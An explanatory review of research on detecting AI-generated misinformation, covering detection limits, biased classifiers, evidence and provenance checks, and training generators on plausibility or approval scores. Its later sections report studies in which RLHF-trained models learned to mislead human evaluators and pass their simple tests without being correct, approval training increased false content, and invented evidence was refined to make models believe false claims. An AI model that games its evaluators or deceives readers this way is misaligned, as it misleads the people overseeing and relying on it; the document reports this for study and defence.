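There is a mathematical limit on how well any detector that sees only the text can separate false texts from true ones. This limit is the total variation distance (TV), the largest value that any detector can achieve for the share of false texts it flags minus the share of true texts it flags. TV is 0 if the true and false texts are distributed identically and 1 if their distributions never overlap.

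By this definition, a detector's catch rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most TV. On a graph of catch rate against false-alarm rate, the best conceivable curve therefore starts at a height of TV, rises at 45 degrees until it reaches 1, and then stays there. The area above it is a triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV. AUC is the area below the curve, so:

AUC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

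| TV | Highest possible AUC | Most falsehoods a detector can catch with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.8 | 0.98 | 81% |

With a TV of 0.2, at least 79% of falsehoods would pass a text-only check that wrongly flags 1% of true texts.

The limit still allows a detector that knows geography to easily reject the claim that the Atlantic is the biggest ocean. That sentence is always false, so it never appears among the true texts, and for such claims TV can be as high as 1. The limit matters when the truth depends on something the detector can't know. Suppose many towns publish the same notice about a library charge, with only the town's name changed, and in half of them the council has made no such decision. If the names don't indicate which notices are true, the detector can only guess.

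The formula also shows that a falsehood is hard to detect when it resembles true texts, which is not quite the same as being plausible. If true notices get plausibility scores between 3 and 5 and false ones get scores between 6 and 7, a detector could catch every false notice by flagging any that scores above 5. Readers wouldn't use this rule, but a program trained on labelled examples might.

Even when single texts are hard to classify, a detector may be able to classify their source. Suppose some feature of style appears in 60% of the posts from one network of accounts and in 40% of everyone else's. One post is weak evidence either way. But with 100 posts from an unknown source, a detector that flags the source if more than half have the feature would be right about 98% of the time, assuming the posts are independent and the detector knows they share a source. This method doesn't show which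 of the source's posts are false, and it doesn't help with a falsehood that someone posts once from a new account.

### Authorship detectors and what readers miss

An authorship detector can use small statistical differences between human and machine text, even if readers don't notice them. *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues, 2019) showed that removing the errors people notice can make these differences larger.

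Ippolito and colleagues compared three settings for how GPT-2 chose each next word. Choosing from the whole vocabulary occasionally produces an odd word, and people quickly notice the nonsense that can follow, so developers often restrict the choice to more likely words. The researchers trained a separate classifier for each setting on hundreds of thousands of texts. They also asked university students, who had first discussed ten examples, to judge whether a person or a machine had written each text, a task where guessing would give 50% accuracy.

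| Words GPT-2 could choose from | Classifier's accuracy | Students' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The 40 likeliest | 88% | 64% |
| The likeliest, up to 96% of the total probability | 81% | 77% |
| All | 79% | 71% |

The texts in the first row were the hardest for the students to detect and the easiest for the classifier. Leaving out unlikely words prevented many mistakes in meaning, but it also made GPT-2 use common words more often than people do. Readers missed this because they don't count words, but a classifier could easily detect it.

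The evidence for a general trade-off is limited. It comes almost entirely from the first row, because the students and the classifiers both did slightly better on the second row than on the third. The students also saw only 50 machine-written texts from each setting, and they judged who wrote each text, not whether it was true.

The classifiers' accuracy also depended heavily on being trained on similar text. In a related test, a classifier trained on texts from the first setting was right only 43.8% of the time on texts from the third, which is worse than guessing. An authorship detector can therefore lose its advantage over readers on text from a generator it wasn't trained on.

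Studies of later models still find statistical differences that readers struggle to see. *Detecting "large language models fingerprint" for Japanese texts generated by six LLMs* reviews successful classifiers for English, Chinese and Japanese, including one that distinguished academic papers written by ChatGPT-3.5 from those written by people with over 99% accuracy. *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle* reports that programs could identify Japanese text from seven language models but people struggled to. For social media, *AI-generated language remains systematically distinguishable from human communication* describes classifiers that used measurable features of style, and the most useful features differed between Bluesky, X and Reddit.

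*A linguistic comparison between human- and AI-generated content* compares human writing with true and false news in Portuguese generated by GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Llama 3.3. The models' texts differed consistently from people's, even when the researchers changed the settings that control how the models choose words. The researchers suggest that the models' more formal, positive and coherent style may make falsehoods more credible and harder for both readers and automated systems to detect. But authorship detectors rely on consistent differences in style, so the same formality could make a falsehood more convincing to readers while making it easier for a program to identify as machine-generated.

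These three models date from 2024, and later ones may leave fainter traces. A statistical difference can also be too small for practical use, as *NormDetect* found at a strict false-alarm rate.

There is some direct evidence that signs of machine authorship can be unrelated to how readers respond to the content. In *A moral Turing test*, people read justifications of moral judgments written by humans and by two older OpenAI models. Features such as length helped them recognise the models' texts but were unrelated to whether they agreed with a text. Agreeing with a moral argument is different from believing a factual claim, so this evidence applies to false statements only by analogy.

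### When a falsity detector learns to recognise machines

In *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models* (2023), Su, Zhuo and colleagues report results that seem to contradict Chen and Shu's. They trained ten classifiers to separate true news from false, and every one caught more of the falsehoods written by ChatGPT than of those written by people. The classifier that was best at catching human-written falsehoods about celebrities was based on the language model RoBERTa-large. The table shows how often it flagged celebrity news as fake.

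| | Written by people | Written or paraphrased by ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| False articles flagged | 78.0% | 99.9% |
| True articles flagged | 19.1% | 75.8% |

The classifier missed almost none of ChatGPT's falsehoods, but it also labeled as false three quarters of the true articles that ChatGPT had paraphrased. Its training data contained true articles by people and false articles by both people and ChatGPT, so every machine-written example was false. The classifier could lower its training error by treating signs of machine authorship as signs of falsehood.

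The classifier may have separated ChatGPT's true and false articles well, even though the gap in that row is only 24 points, compared with 59 for human-written articles. The gap depends on the threshold, as the discernment gap does for readers. By the bell-curve formula, d′ is about 2.3 for ChatGPT's texts and 1.6 for people's. The classifier may have given both the true and the false ChatGPT articles such high scores that most of the true ones ended up above the threshold. It may also have separated them without recognising falsehoods, because ChatGPT had paraphrased complete articles to make the true texts but had written the false ones from a title and a short description, and the classifier may have picked up that difference.

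Su and colleagues then added paraphrased true articles to the training data. The retrained classifier accepted 90.7% of paraphrased true articles, up from 24.2%, and caught 84.5% of the human-written falsehoods, up from 78.0%. Their comparison leaves out ChatGPT's falsehoods, so it doesn't show how much of the original 99.9% catch rate depended on recognising machine-written text.

The bias matters more as honest writers use language models more. Out of 1,000 true articles, the original classifier would wrongly flag 191 if people had written them all, but about 474 if ChatGPT had paraphrased half of them.

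Much of the conflict between the two studies comes from the detectors they used.

| | Chen and Shu | Su and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Detectors | Readers and general-purpose language models | Classifiers trained on labelled news |
| Machine-written examples in training | No training for the task | All false |
| True texts in the test | None | Human-written and paraphrased by ChatGPT |
| Machine-written falsehoods compared with human-written ones | Mostly harder to catch | Easier to catch |

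The readers in the first study had no reason to treat ChatGPT's style as a sign of falsehood, and may even have found it reassuring. The classifiers in the second study had learned from their training data to associate that style with fake articles. A false article in ChatGPT's style could therefore be harder than usual for readers to detect but easier than usual for these classifiers.

Su, Cardie and Nakov point out in *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models* that earlier research assumed either that people wrote all news or that all machine-written news was fake. If all the machine-written texts in a test are fake, a detector can score well by recognising machine writing, and the test's designers could easily mistake this for an ability to recognise falsehoods. A better test includes true and false texts from both people and machines, and reports the false-alarm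 rate separately for each kind of author.

### Detectors that look up evidence

A detector with access to evidence can check a claim against the facts, so a reassuring style needn't protect a falsehood. The content of the claim matters more. "On 3 March, Ostley's council voted 7–4 to charge two crowns for entry to the library" may seem more credible than "Ostley may charge for its library" because it sounds as if the writer has seen the minutes. But it also makes several claims that the minutes could refute, while the other sentence is so vague that almost no evidence could refute it.

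Details that raise a false claim's plausibility score can also lower its evasion rate, because each false detail gives a check another chance to expose the claim. If a check has an independent 20% chance of exposing each false detail, it has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of exposing at least one of five. But credible detail doesn't always make a falsehood easier to refute, because some of it may be true and some may be impossible to look up. In VEX-Bench, how credible an article's sources looked was largely independent of how many of its claims had support.

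The text itself still matters when a detector checks evidence. For posts that combine a picture with a caption, Amarasinghe, Singh and Singh (2026), in *D-SECURE*, distinguish detectors that look for signs of editing from fact-checking programs that search the web. An entirely invented post can pass a detector that looks for editing if its picture and caption fit together. A fact-checking program may refute that post but overlook a small change to an otherwise accurate one. In their test of a fact-checking program on posts from a collection of edited news items, the program never rejected an unaltered post but performed poorly on subtle edits.

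Their system therefore uses both the fact-checking program and the editing detector. If the program refutes a post, that verdict stands. If the program supports the post or finds too little evidence, the system uses the editing detector to determine whether someone has altered it. A post can be labelled as supported by evidence but locally manipulated, which a single falsity score would not show.

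Plausibility can also affect whether anyone looks for evidence. Suppose that readers who look up a false claim discover that it is false 90% of the time, however plausible it seems. If they look up half of the claims that seem implausible and a tenth of those that seem plausible, they will detect 45% of the implausible falsehoods but only 9% of the plausible ones. Professional fact-checkers might instead be more likely to check plausible falsehoods, since believability is a reason to check a claim sooner in the questionnaire by Sehat and colleagues.

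The evidence must also exist and be reliable. There may be no record yet against which to check a claim about a decision made this morning. Wei and colleagues describe attacks that plant false documents where automated fact-checkers will find them. A detector that relies on such a document can accept a falsehood, however implausible a reader would find it.

### Images, accounts and provenance

The same distinctions apply to images that contain text, such as notices, receipts and screenshots of news sites. For *SYNCRED-BENCH*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made 600 such images with GPT Image 2 and collected 450 real images of similar kinds. Twenty university students judged a mix of 100 generated and 100 real images, with five students judging each one.

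| Detector | Generated images caught | Real images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Individual students | 60.2% | 35.8% |
| Majority of five students | 63.0% | 27.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.5% | 4.0% |
| Hive AI, a commercial detector | 75.2% | 0.9% |

The students' catch rate looks close to those of the two programs, but the students wrongly flagged far more real images. Under the bell-curve model, students cautious enough to flag only 5% of the real images would catch about 15% of the generated ones.

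Most programs did much worse than the two in the table. With false alarms limited to 5%, the 15 general-purpose models tested caught 10.5% of the generated images on average, and three commercial detectors averaged 57.6%. The 10.5% figure may be slightly too low, because Yang and colleagues kept a model's original result if it flagged fewer than 5% of the real images, and a looser threshold might have let it catch more. GPT-5.4, for example, caught 11.5% of the generated images while wrongly flagging 2.4% of the real ones.

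When the general-purpose models mistook a generated image for a real one, their explanations often cited features that make an image look credible. About 66% of these explanations mentioned an orderly layout or template, and 61% mentioned the conventions of an app or screenshot. If the explanations are accurate, the models judged the images much as a trusting reader would, and a more credible design would help an image pass as real. But a model's explanation isn't direct evidence of how it reached its answer.

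The benchmark can't show whether more plausible images are harder to detect. Its labels record whether a program generated an image, not whether its message is false, and Yang and colleagues treated every generated image as untrustworthy evidence. They also didn't ask ordinary users how credible each image seemed. To test the link directly, researchers would need credibility ratings for every image, which they could compare with how often each detector missed it.

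Yang and colleagues recommend relying more on provenance, which is information about an image's origin and edits. Some image generators add a watermark, a hidden signal that a matching program can detect. The program checks only for this signal, so a more official-looking layout doesn't help the notice escape detection. A missing watermark is weak evidence that an image is real, because many generators don't add one.

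Platforms can also check account behaviour, which is separate from the wording. A platform might notice that 200 new accounts posted about Ostley's library within the same minute, however convincing the posts were. But these signals can mislead too. Wei and colleagues review research on bots that imitate ordinary users and on fake engagement that makes a story look popular. How well a falsehood escapes this kind of check depends on how well the accounts imitate real people, which a plausibility score for the text doesn't measure.

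Like authorship detectors, provenance and account records do not establish whether a claim is true. A real photograph can have a false caption, and Ostley's council could use an image generator to design an accurate notice.

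## Selecting or training a generator on a plausibility score

Researchers can use a plausibility score to choose which of a language model's texts to keep, or to train the model to write texts that score higher. Both uses tend to make the score a worse measure of plausibility, because they favour texts that the scorer overrates as well as texts that readers would find plausible. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people try to maximise it.

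### Choosing the highest-scoring text

Suppose a generator writes 100 notices about the Ostley library, and a researcher keeps the one that a judge model scores highest. If the judge's scores follow a bell curve, the highest of the 100 will on average be 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. What readers think of that notice depends on r, the correlation between the judge's scores and readers' ratings:

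readers' expected rating of the chosen text = r × E(n)

Here E(n) is the average highest value among n draws from a standard bell curve, and the rating is in standard deviations above the mean for all the texts. If r is 0.45, as in the earlier example of a judge and seven readers, readers will on average rate the chosen notice 1.1 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.5 if it had been chosen using their own ratings.

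| Texts to choose from | Readers choose | A judge with r = 0.45 chooses | A judge with r = 0.22 chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.13 | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.46 | 0.71 |

When r is 0.45, letting the judge choose from 100 notices works about as well as letting readers choose from five. Readers would find the judge's choice less plausible than the average notice in roughly one case in nine.

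The judge's score of 2.5 standard deviations above the mean therefore overstates readers' opinion of the winning notice by 1.4. A second judge may not reveal the problem. If the two judges' scores correlate at 0.8, the second will on average put the notice 2.0 standard deviations above the mean and seem to confirm the choice. This is a realistic danger, because Xu and colleagues found that judges agreed far more with one another than with readers.

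Human ratings have a milder version of the same problem. In the earlier example, the average of seven readers had a reliability of 0.64. If one panel of seven rated a notice 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, a new panel would be expected to rate it only about 1.6 above, because the first panel's rating was partly luck. A researcher who selects texts by their ratings should therefore collect new ratings from different readers before reporting how plausible the selected texts are.

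Training can produce texts unlike those used to measure the correlation, whereas selection only picks from what the generator already writes. Suppose a judge slightly overrates notices that mention the weather. This has little effect while few notices mention it, but training on the judge's scores could lead the generator to mention it every time. The scores would then rise without the notices becoming more plausible to readers, so the correlation of 0.45 would no longer apply and the formula would overstate the gain.

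### A plausibility filter can select true statements

A text can also score well because it is true. Suppose half of 1,000 candidate statements are false, and a filter keeps 80% of the true ones and 40% of the false ones. That leaves 400 true statements and 200 false ones, so a third are false. A stricter filter that keeps 40% of the true statements and 5% of the false ones would leave 200 true and 25 false, so only 11% would be false. A researcher who assumed that all the remaining statements were false would mostly be studying how people respond to true statements.

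*Beyond Belief* shows that this is a practical concern. The researchers asked four language models for misleading narratives about recent events in five areas, including health and elections. GPT-4o-mini then estimated how believable each narrative would seem to an average reader, from 0 to 1, and predicted whether people would share it. The researchers kept the 8,201 of 10,794 narratives that scored at least 0.6 for credibility and that GPT-4o-mini predicted people would share.

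Two annotators then checked the facts in 150 of the accepted narratives. They classed 114 as true, 28 as unverifiable and 8 as misleading, and found none verifiably false. All eight misleading narratives contained an invented statistic that came from the researchers' instructions. On the 60 narratives that both checked, the annotators often disagreed about whether a narrative was true or unverifiable, but always agreed about whether it was problematic.

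A sample of 150 can miss rare cases, and the 95% confidence interval for the share of false narratives runs up to 2.5%, or about 205 of the 8,201. Even so, the collection is clearly not one of plausible falsehoods, and the researchers wrote a separate set of false notices for their experiments on how models act.

The audit covered only accepted narratives, so it doesn't show how much of this result comes from the filter, but the filter can't explain all of it. At least 97.5% of the accepted narratives were probably not verifiably false, and they alone make up about 74% of all the candidates. The generators must therefore have written mostly true or uncheckable text before any selection, despite their instructions. A request for misinformation is no more reliable than a high plausibility score as evidence that a statement is false, so researchers need to check each statement separately.

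The filter also did little to select narratives that people found trustworthy. People rated the accepted narratives only 0.29 points higher than the rejected ones, and the judge's credibility scores correlated at only 0.22 with the average of two people's ratings. The two people's ratings correlated with each other at 0.44, which implies that noise limits any judge's correlation with their average to about 0.78. Correcting for this noise raises the judge's correlation only to about 0.28.

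In a second test, two people compared pairs of narratives and picked the one that seemed more trustworthy. They agreed on 46 of the pairs in which the judge had accepted one narrative and rejected the other. In those 46 pairs, they picked the accepted narrative 29 times and the rejected one 17 times, a difference that could be due to chance.

The effect was probably so small because the judge accepted most of the narratives and its scores correlated only weakly (0.22) with readers' ratings. If the judge had ranked the narratives on a single bell-shaped scale and kept the top 76%, the accepted ones would have averaged just 0.4 standard deviations above the mean on that scale, and less than 0.1 on the readers' scale. A stricter filter would have had more effect, but as the table above shows, even choosing the best of 100 would have raised readers' ratings by only about 0.55 standard deviations.

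The judge's acceptance rate also varied with the kind of text. With topic and event held constant, it accepted 90% of third-person reports but only 45% of texts containing an instruction to the reader. A collection built with this filter would therefore contain few messages that resemble scams, which are among the falsehoods that most need studying.

### Refining the evidence for false claims

*The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called MisBelief. The researchers had GPT-4.1 distort verified news articles into 4,800 short claims that were meant to be false, at three levels of difficulty. Easy claims openly contradicted well-known facts, while hard ones stayed close to the article but changed its meaning. GPT-4.1 then invented three pieces of supporting evidence for each claim. It kept the claims fixed but criticised and revised the evidence over several rounds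 to make it seem more authentic.

Several language models then rated how strongly they believed each claim, from 1 to 5. The table shows GPT-5's average ratings.

| Evidence shown with the claim | Easy claims | Medium claims | Hard claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.19 | 1.70 | 1.94 |
| First draft | 1.26 | 1.61 | 1.72 |
| After one round of revision | 2.39 | 3.28 | 3.57 |
| After three rounds | 2.86 | 3.65 | 3.91 |

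The first drafts barely changed GPT-5's belief in the easy claims and slightly reduced its belief in the others, perhaps because weak evidence made it more suspicious. After three rounds, its average belief in the hard claims had risen from 1.94 to 3.91, well above the middle of the scale.

Wan and colleagues also tested the method for five rounds on misinformation from 16 existing collections. GPT-5's average belief was 1.65 without evidence, 2.80 after one round, 3.02 after three and 3.14 after five, so about 92% of the increase came in the first three rounds. The ratings after three rounds varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.41, so GPT-5 probably accepted some of these claims and still rejected others.

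The revisions also raised other models' average belief in the hard claims, from 2.00 to 3.39 for Llama3-8B and from 2.56 to 3.85 for Qwen2.5-72B. After three rounds, Qwen-turbo's average belief in these claims was higher when it reasoned before answering (4.05) than when it did not (3.36). Wan and colleagues suggest that reasoning models put too much weight on whether the evidence is consistent and too little on whether it is true.

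These ratings measure something narrower than how plausible a claim is to a reader who comes across it. The models were asked to answer based on the evidence provided, and that evidence, if treated as genuine, gave good reason to believe the claim. Some of the hard claims were also misleading because they left out context, and may not have been strictly false.

The human part of the study is also limited. Two experts in misinformation detection rated the credibility of 200 pieces of evidence without looking anything up. Their average rating was 3.79 out of 5, and they rated 89.5% of the evidence at least 3 ("moderately credible"). This shows that invented evidence can look credible to specialists who have only its text, but not that people would have believed the claims, which the experts didn't rate.

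Wan and colleagues also tested a defence in which a model added a note about what the evidence seemed intended to make people believe. GPT-5's average belief in the hard claims fell from 3.91 to 2.81 with notes by GPT-4.1, but only to 3.37 with its own notes. GPT-4.1's notes may have worked better partly because GPT-4.1 had also written the evidence, an advantage that a real defender would seldom have. These figures are for false claims, so they don't show whether the notes would also reduce belief in true claims with honest evidence.

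### Persuasion strategies and briefed readers

Wan and colleagues gave the generator criticism of each text. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* instead gave its generator general knowledge of how misinformation persuades people. The study used a language model to identify the persuasion strategies in 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages, and measured how common each strategy was and which tended to occur together. A generator given different amounts of this information then wrote 2,000 false claims about 20 recent events.

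One hundred simulated readers rated the claims from 1 to 7. When the generator had no information about strategies, its claims averaged 2.68. The most effective version of the information raised the average to 2.94, and adding details specific to each topic did not raise it further. False claims that had circulated about the same events averaged 3.13.

The increase of 0.26 is small on a seven-point scale, and even the improved claims averaged well below the midpoint of 4. The real claims also had the selection advantage described earlier, because each had attracted a fact-checker's attention.

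The researchers then briefed the simulated readers on the same strategies and reminded them that persuasive language doesn't make a claim false. Average belief in the improved claims fell to about 2.36, lower than the 2.68 for ordinary generated claims before the briefing. Knowing the strategies thus helped the readers more than it helped the generator. Simulated readers based on Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the same reversal.

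This test contained only false claims, so it can't show whether the briefing improved the simulated readers' judgement or only made them more suspicious. A separate test used ordinary generated claims and also included true ones. In that test, the briefing lowered the readers' average rating of false claims from 3.25 to 2.63 and raised their average rating of true claims from 4.03 to 4.69. The discernment gap grew from 0.77 to 2.06 points.

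The briefing had a much weaker effect on people than on simulated readers. The researchers randomly assigned 749 American adults to five groups, which received the full briefing, parts of it, a reminder to think about accuracy, or nothing. Each person rated 7 true and 13 false claims. The discernment gap was 0.23 points larger with the full briefing than with none, a difference that could be due to chance, although AUC rose slightly, as described earlier. In simulated readers, the gap had grown by 1.29 points.

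The briefing seemed to help people most when they knew little about the topic, increasing the gap by 0.42 points for unfamiliar topics and only 0.04 for familiar ones. It did not make people more suspicious of true claims, whose ratings averaged between 5.08 and 5.09 in all five groups. However, only 85% of people in the groups that learned about strategies finished the study, compared with 92% in the others, so those who remained may have been unusually motivated.

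The researchers chose not to show people the improved falsehoods, to avoid exposing them to a large amount of deliberately persuasive false content. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether knowledge of strategies makes generated falsehoods more believable to people, or whether the briefing would cancel such an effect. People and simulated readers differed greatly in the first experiment, which is a reason not to assume either.

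### Training a generator and a detector in turn

A detector trained on one collection of falsehoods may miss those written later. Some researchers therefore train a detector and a generator against each other. The generator writes false articles and learns from those that get past the detector, and the detector then learns from the new articles. This is meant to improve the detector, but it can also produce a generator that is better at deceiving.

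In *A Symbolic Adversarial Learning Framework for Evolving Fake News Generation and Detection* (Tian, Ho and Chen, 2025), the generator improved more than the detector. Language models rewrote the instructions for both after each round, and the models' parameters stayed fixed. The study used false posts from the Chinese platform Weibo and false English articles about celebrities.

After one round of rewriting, five existing detectors' F1 scores for recognising false items fell by an average of 53% on the Chinese posts and 34% on the English articles. The effect varied greatly. On the Chinese posts, DeepSeek V3's score fell from 0.72 to 0.11, possibly in part because the model had also written the new versions. On the English articles, a smaller classifier trained for the task fell only from 0.61 to 0.59. A second round had less effect. For one detector on the Chinese posts, the first round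 reduced the score by 0.21 and the second by 0.04.

The detector improved much less, catching 21.7% of rewritten falsehoods in Chinese, up from 16.5%, and 53.4% in English, up from 44.9%. The update also gave it information about the generator's instructions, which a platform would rarely have. The reported scores show that this test contained no true items, so the detector may simply have become more willing to call things false. Tian and colleagues tested the updated detector only on their own generator's falsehoods, so its gains may not carry over to other generators.

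They also asked people to classify 100 rewritten false items and 100 real ones in each language. The English results imply that people recognised about 14% of the false articles and wrongly judged about 18% of the real ones to be false, so they couldn't tell the two apart. People had done much better with the original English articles, but the two results aren't directly comparable, because half the articles in the later test were false, while the scores imply that at most about a third were false in the earlier one. The comparison for Chinese posts doesn't have this obvious problem, and people's F1 score on those fell from 0.71 to 0.51.

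*RADAR* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the detector's gains carry over to articles from other sources. The generator changed facts in real news articles, and the detector could look up related news before classifying an article. The generator and detector both improved over five rounds. The paper compared this method with two simpler ones that used the same number of generated articles but never updated the generator. It tested all three on a benchmark built by other researchers and on articles by GPT-5.3 Instant, which was not used in training. The table shows the range of AUC across three generators used for training.

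| How the detector was trained | Benchmark | Articles by GPT-5.3 Instant |
|---|---|---|
| Once, on articles from an unchanging generator | 0.64–0.71 | 0.59–0.66 |
| In five rounds, with an unchanging generator | 0.68–0.71 | 0.63–0.67 |
| In five rounds, with an improving generator | 0.74–0.76 | 0.69–0.70 |

The gains carried over to the unseen generator. AUC was about 5 to 6 points lower than on the benchmark, but the detector trained against an improving generator still scored 3 to 5 points higher than the better of the two alternatives. Looking up evidence helped even more. Without it, the same training gave an AUC of only 0.60 to 0.61 on the articles by GPT-5.3 Instant.

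An AUC of 0.70 is still too low for many uses. Under the bell-curve model, a detector with that score would catch only about 6% of false articles if it wrongly flagged 1% of true ones. Ma and colleagues used one main collection of news and did not repeat training with different random starting points, so some differences between methods may be due to chance. They did not have people rate the generated articles, so it isn't known whether the articles that fooled the detector also became more plausible to readers.

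### Training on human approval

Developers often train a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A separate model, the reward model, learns to predict these ratings, and the chatbot learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. People can judge answers only by whether they seem right, so this training can reward plausible mistakes even if everyone involved wants correct answers.

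Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two small models. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote computer programs. The researchers trained two versions of the first model, one on general preferences from a public chatbot comparison site and one on ratings of similar arguments. People then judged whether the models' answers were correct, without being told whether each answer came from before or after training. Thirty-five people had three minutes for each question, and ten students had ten minutes for each program.

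| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval of all answers | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, ratings of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' answers were barely more accurate after training. The last two columns, which are in effect plausibility scores for wrong answers, rose by 18 to 24 points. When the reward was based on ratings of arguments, people's verdicts were wrong 58.5% of the time, up from 42.9% before training and worse than guessing.

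Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the evaluators' extra mistakes. They used the full three minutes for questions both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the programs it wrote after training. Depending on the task, between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more mistakes after the training, so a few gullible people can't account for the result either.

The programming reward shows why a score that predicts people's judgments well can be dangerous as a target. Wen and colleagues had noticed that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests available. This reward correlated with people's judgments at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between two people's judgments and higher than the 0.49 for actual correctness. Training on it taught the model to pass the evaluators' checks without writing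 more correct programs.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for correct answers. These models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself. The researchers could reward correctness because the tasks had known answers, but for many news claims, nobody has established the answer yet.

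The study is evidence that training on approval can make mistakes more convincing. Its models were small even for 2024, and its time limits prevented evaluators from checking everything, so it doesn't show how large the effect is in current chatbots or with more careful evaluators. The mistakes were also hard to detect by examining the model's internal activity. A method that does this had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than chance on this study's programs.

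In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models on audience approval. Two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts based on real products, candidates and news articles. Twenty simulated readers chose between two versions of each text. El and Zou then trained the models on the versions that most readers preferred and, in one form of the training, on the readers' reasons as well. They instructed the models to remain truthful.

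GPT-4o checked the texts for false or misleading content. The table shows the results of training on both choices and reasons. Guessing would give a win rate of 50%.

| Model and task | Win rate against the untrained model | Texts flagged before training | Texts flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
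| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |

In their summary, El and Zou report the first row as a 188.6% rise in disinformation. The relative increase is correct, but it amounts to about three more flagged posts per hundred. If each model wrote one text for each of the 1,024 test items, the number of flagged posts rose from about 17 to 49, and the number of flagged sales pitches from Llama rose from about 23 to 27, which could easily be chance. El and Zou also pair a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, although the first figure comes from Llama and the second from Qwen, trained by a different method.

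The check also counted small inaccuracies. In one example, the source article said a bombing had killed at least 78 people, while the post said 80. An error like this matters in news about a disaster, but the percentages don't measure the share of posts that were wholly invented.

The simulated readers judged which text they preferred, not which was most plausible. El and Zou tested people's preferences only for Llama's sales pitches. People said that the trained model's pitch would make them more likely to buy the product in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% among simulated readers. This is good evidence that the gain in appeal carried over to people for that task, but it is little evidence about disinformation, because false content in those pitches had hardly increased.

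After training, Llama's social media posts were more popular and contained less false content, so training for approval doesn't always increase falsehood. Llama started with a much higher rate of false content than Qwen, and both were near 5% after training. The audience's preferences may have made the two models' posts more similar, but two models are too few to tell.

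## What plausibility scores predict about belief, sharing and action

A plausibility rating records what a reader thinks shortly after seeing a statement. Researchers usually collect such ratings because they care about any of four later outcomes.

| Outcome | Example: a resident reads that Ostley will charge for its library | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting belief | Still expects the charge a month later | Ask again after a delay |
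| Sharing | Tells the neighbours | Ask about willingness to share, or count reposts |
| Changed attitude | Thinks less of the council | Compare the opinions of people who did and didn't read the claim |
| Action | Returns all their books early | Observe or simulate behaviour |

Belief, sharing and action don't always occur together. A resident may doubt the claim but return the books to be safe, or believe it and do nothing.

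### Why belief and sharing come apart

Some researchers, including Xu and colleagues in their audit of judge models, collect ratings of credibility and willingness to share separately. In *Comparing the willingness to share for human-generated vs. AI-generated fake news*, Bashardoust and colleagues asked participants whether each of the false COVID-19 items described earlier was accurate and whether they would share it. On average, participants rated 49.6% of the human-written items as accurate, but 36.3% of the machine-written ones. They were willing to share 11.59% of the human-written items and 11.94% of the machine-written ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

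The correlation between accuracy ratings and answers to the sharing question was only 0.162. This is partly because the sharing question was yes-or-no and 12% of answers were "yes". If accuracy ratings followed a bell curve, the correlation could be at most about 0.6, even if people shared exactly the items they found most accurate, but 0.162 is still far below that limit.

One explanation is that people often don't think about accuracy when they decide what to share. *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media* (Pennycook, McPhetres and colleagues, 2020) found that Americans were far worse at telling true from false content when deciding what to share than when asked directly about accuracy. The review *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* (2022) describes experiments that randomly assigned people either to rate the accuracy of stories or to say whether they would share them. Truth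 strongly predicted accuracy ratings, but whether a story suited a person's politics predicted sharing much better than truth did.

If inattention causes the gap, reminding people about accuracy should narrow it. *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach for reducing the spread* (2022) pooled experiments that tested such reminders and measured willingness to share on a scale from 0 to 1. People were more willing to share true headlines than false ones, and reminders increased that difference from 0.053 to 0.091, or by about 72%. However, reminders reduced willingness to share false headlines by only 10%, so the kind of inattention they can fix explains only a small part of that willingness.

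Some of the gap between belief and sharing may also come from how researchers word their questions. In *Question framing affects accurate-inaccurate discrimination in responses to sharing questions* (2024), people's sharing answers distinguished true from false better when researchers asked them to respond to claims to the best of their knowledge than when researchers asked them to consider stories. The wording made no difference to accuracy answers.

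People also share things to win approval. *Changing the incentive structure of social media platforms* (2023) points out that likes and dislikes don't depend on whether a post is true. In six experiments with 951 participants, people shared considerably more true information relative to false when these rewards depended on truth.

Belief still has some influence on sharing. In *Hedging, ambiguity, and the rejection of misinformation* (2026), Chinese readers were more willing to share a debunked claim when they had misjudged it as true. However, they judged each claim before saying whether they would share it, which may have made them think more about accuracy than usual.

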